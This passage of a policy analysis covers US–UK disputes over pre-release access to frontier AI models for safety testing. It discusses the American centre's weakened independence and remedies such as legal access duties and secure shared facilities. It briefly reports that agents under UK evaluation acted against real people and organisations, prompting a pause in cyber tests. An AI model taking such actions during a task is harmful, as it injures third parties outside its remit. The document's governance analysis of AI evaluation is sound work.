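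A developer could also ask its own government to object to a foreign test. The developer would then avoid the test without refusing it directly, and the decision would look like a matter of national security. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did this in September.

### Doubts about the institutes

If the White House denies UK AISI access to a model, Britain could still ask for the American evaluation results. It would then need to trust the American centre, CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

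CAISSI has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August members of Congress began to ask why it had stopped so suddenly. Its testing standards were already unclear when it expanded its voluntary evaluations earlier in the year, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Without new reports, outsiders have little to judge its work by. Secrecy might be justified for a classified test, and the centre could still send results to allies privately. Britain could receive them through the Five Eyes intelligence channel, but the EU AI Office and most of the Network's members have no equivalent.

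Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a similar account from The Information, a news site. About six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Three senior CAISSI officials were to move to the White House and report to them. A White House official blamed poor co-ordination with the Commerce Department.

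Cairncross's office had asked developers to keep their models from the British. If both reports are right, Cairncross has a say over when Britain may test a model and also helps run the body whose results Britain would have to rely on until then.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be true, but a foreign government would care more about the risk of interference. If UK AISI received an American report that a model was safe to release, it would want to know whether anyone outside the testing team had changed the report.

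American officials could have doubts about the British institute too. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after disclosing in August that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations, and it resumed most of its work only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). UK AISI therefore probably could not have run those tests on Mythos 5.1 for most of September, even if Anthropic had supplied the model. The American official did not cite concern about the institute's security, though it would have been a better reason for delay than the developers' nationality.

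### Ways to protect access

Four remedies could make another dispute less likely or less harmful. Each needs the agreement of someone who has a reason to refuse.

| Remedy | Who would have to agree | Main cost | Would it have given UK AISI Mythos 5.1 before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to give access | Parliament | Developers might withhold products | Only if it covered models not on sale in Britain |
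| Simultaneous access | The White House and developers | The US loses its head start | Yes |
| Secure shared facility | Both governments and developers | Money, security clearances, less independent testing | Only if the US let British staff use the model |
| Agreed disclosure rules | The institutes and developers, with their governments' consent | Slower and less detailed publication | No, but Britain could have received warnings |

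Parliament could require developers to let UK AISI test a model before they sell it in Britain. This rule alone would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic launched it only for American organisations. The law would need to apply to the underlying model, so that if Anthropic sold Fable 5.1 in Britain, it would also have to give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Developers would probably object that this gave Britain a say over products not sold there.

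A legal duty would help a developer resist an informal request from the White House, since the company could reply that it had no choice under British law. It would help much less against an export control, because the company would then have to break American law, break British law or stop selling in Britain, and it would almost certainly stop selling in Britain. The EU's power to demand access has the same weakness.

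Simultaneous access would address the September dispute most directly, but it would require the White House to give up the advantage it was trying to protect. A compromise would be to give the United States a head start of fixed length. Trump's order of June 2026 already allows the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. If UK AISI then tested the model for two weeks, a developer that waited for both governments would wait up to 44 days. If the British tests began on day 16 instead, both would finish by day 30, and the United States would still have the model to itself for 15 days.

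In return, Britain's larger institute could take over some of the tests from CAISSI, which is short of money and staff. The White House would have to decide whether that help was worth more than another two weeks of exclusive access.

In a secure shared facility, evaluators from both countries would use the model on machines that prevented copying. This would address concerns about theft and leaks, but the site would need funding and an agreement on who could enter. Putting it in the United States would not be enough to secure British access. UK AISI announced a San Francisco office in 2024, but the June ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. British staff would need standing permission that could not be withdrawn suddenly in a new dispute.

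A more secure site may also make the test less realistic. A model without internet access cannot download the tools that a real attacker would use, so its score may be too low. The institutes would also need to design their tests separately, so that the tests did not share blind spots.

Disclosure rules would be easier to adopt and would not require legislation. Before a test began, the parties could agree that the developer would receive every detail, that allied governments would learn which software was at risk and how urgently to act, and that the public would get a summary once there was a fix. This would help British hospitals prepare, although it would not show Britain everything the model could do. The developer could ask the evaluator to remove instructions that an attacker might use, but should not be able to change the conclusions.

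The rules would also need deadlines for reporting accidents. UK AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July, according to its *Incident Report*, and told OpenAI on 3 August. A 72-hour limit, like the one New York sets for developers, would have halved that delay. OpenAI said in August that it would discuss common testing practices with national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers. It was also reviewing how it handles evaluators' requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. Developers have good reason to want secure tests, but if they alone decide when an evaluator may switch off the safeguards, they also control how demanding the test can be.
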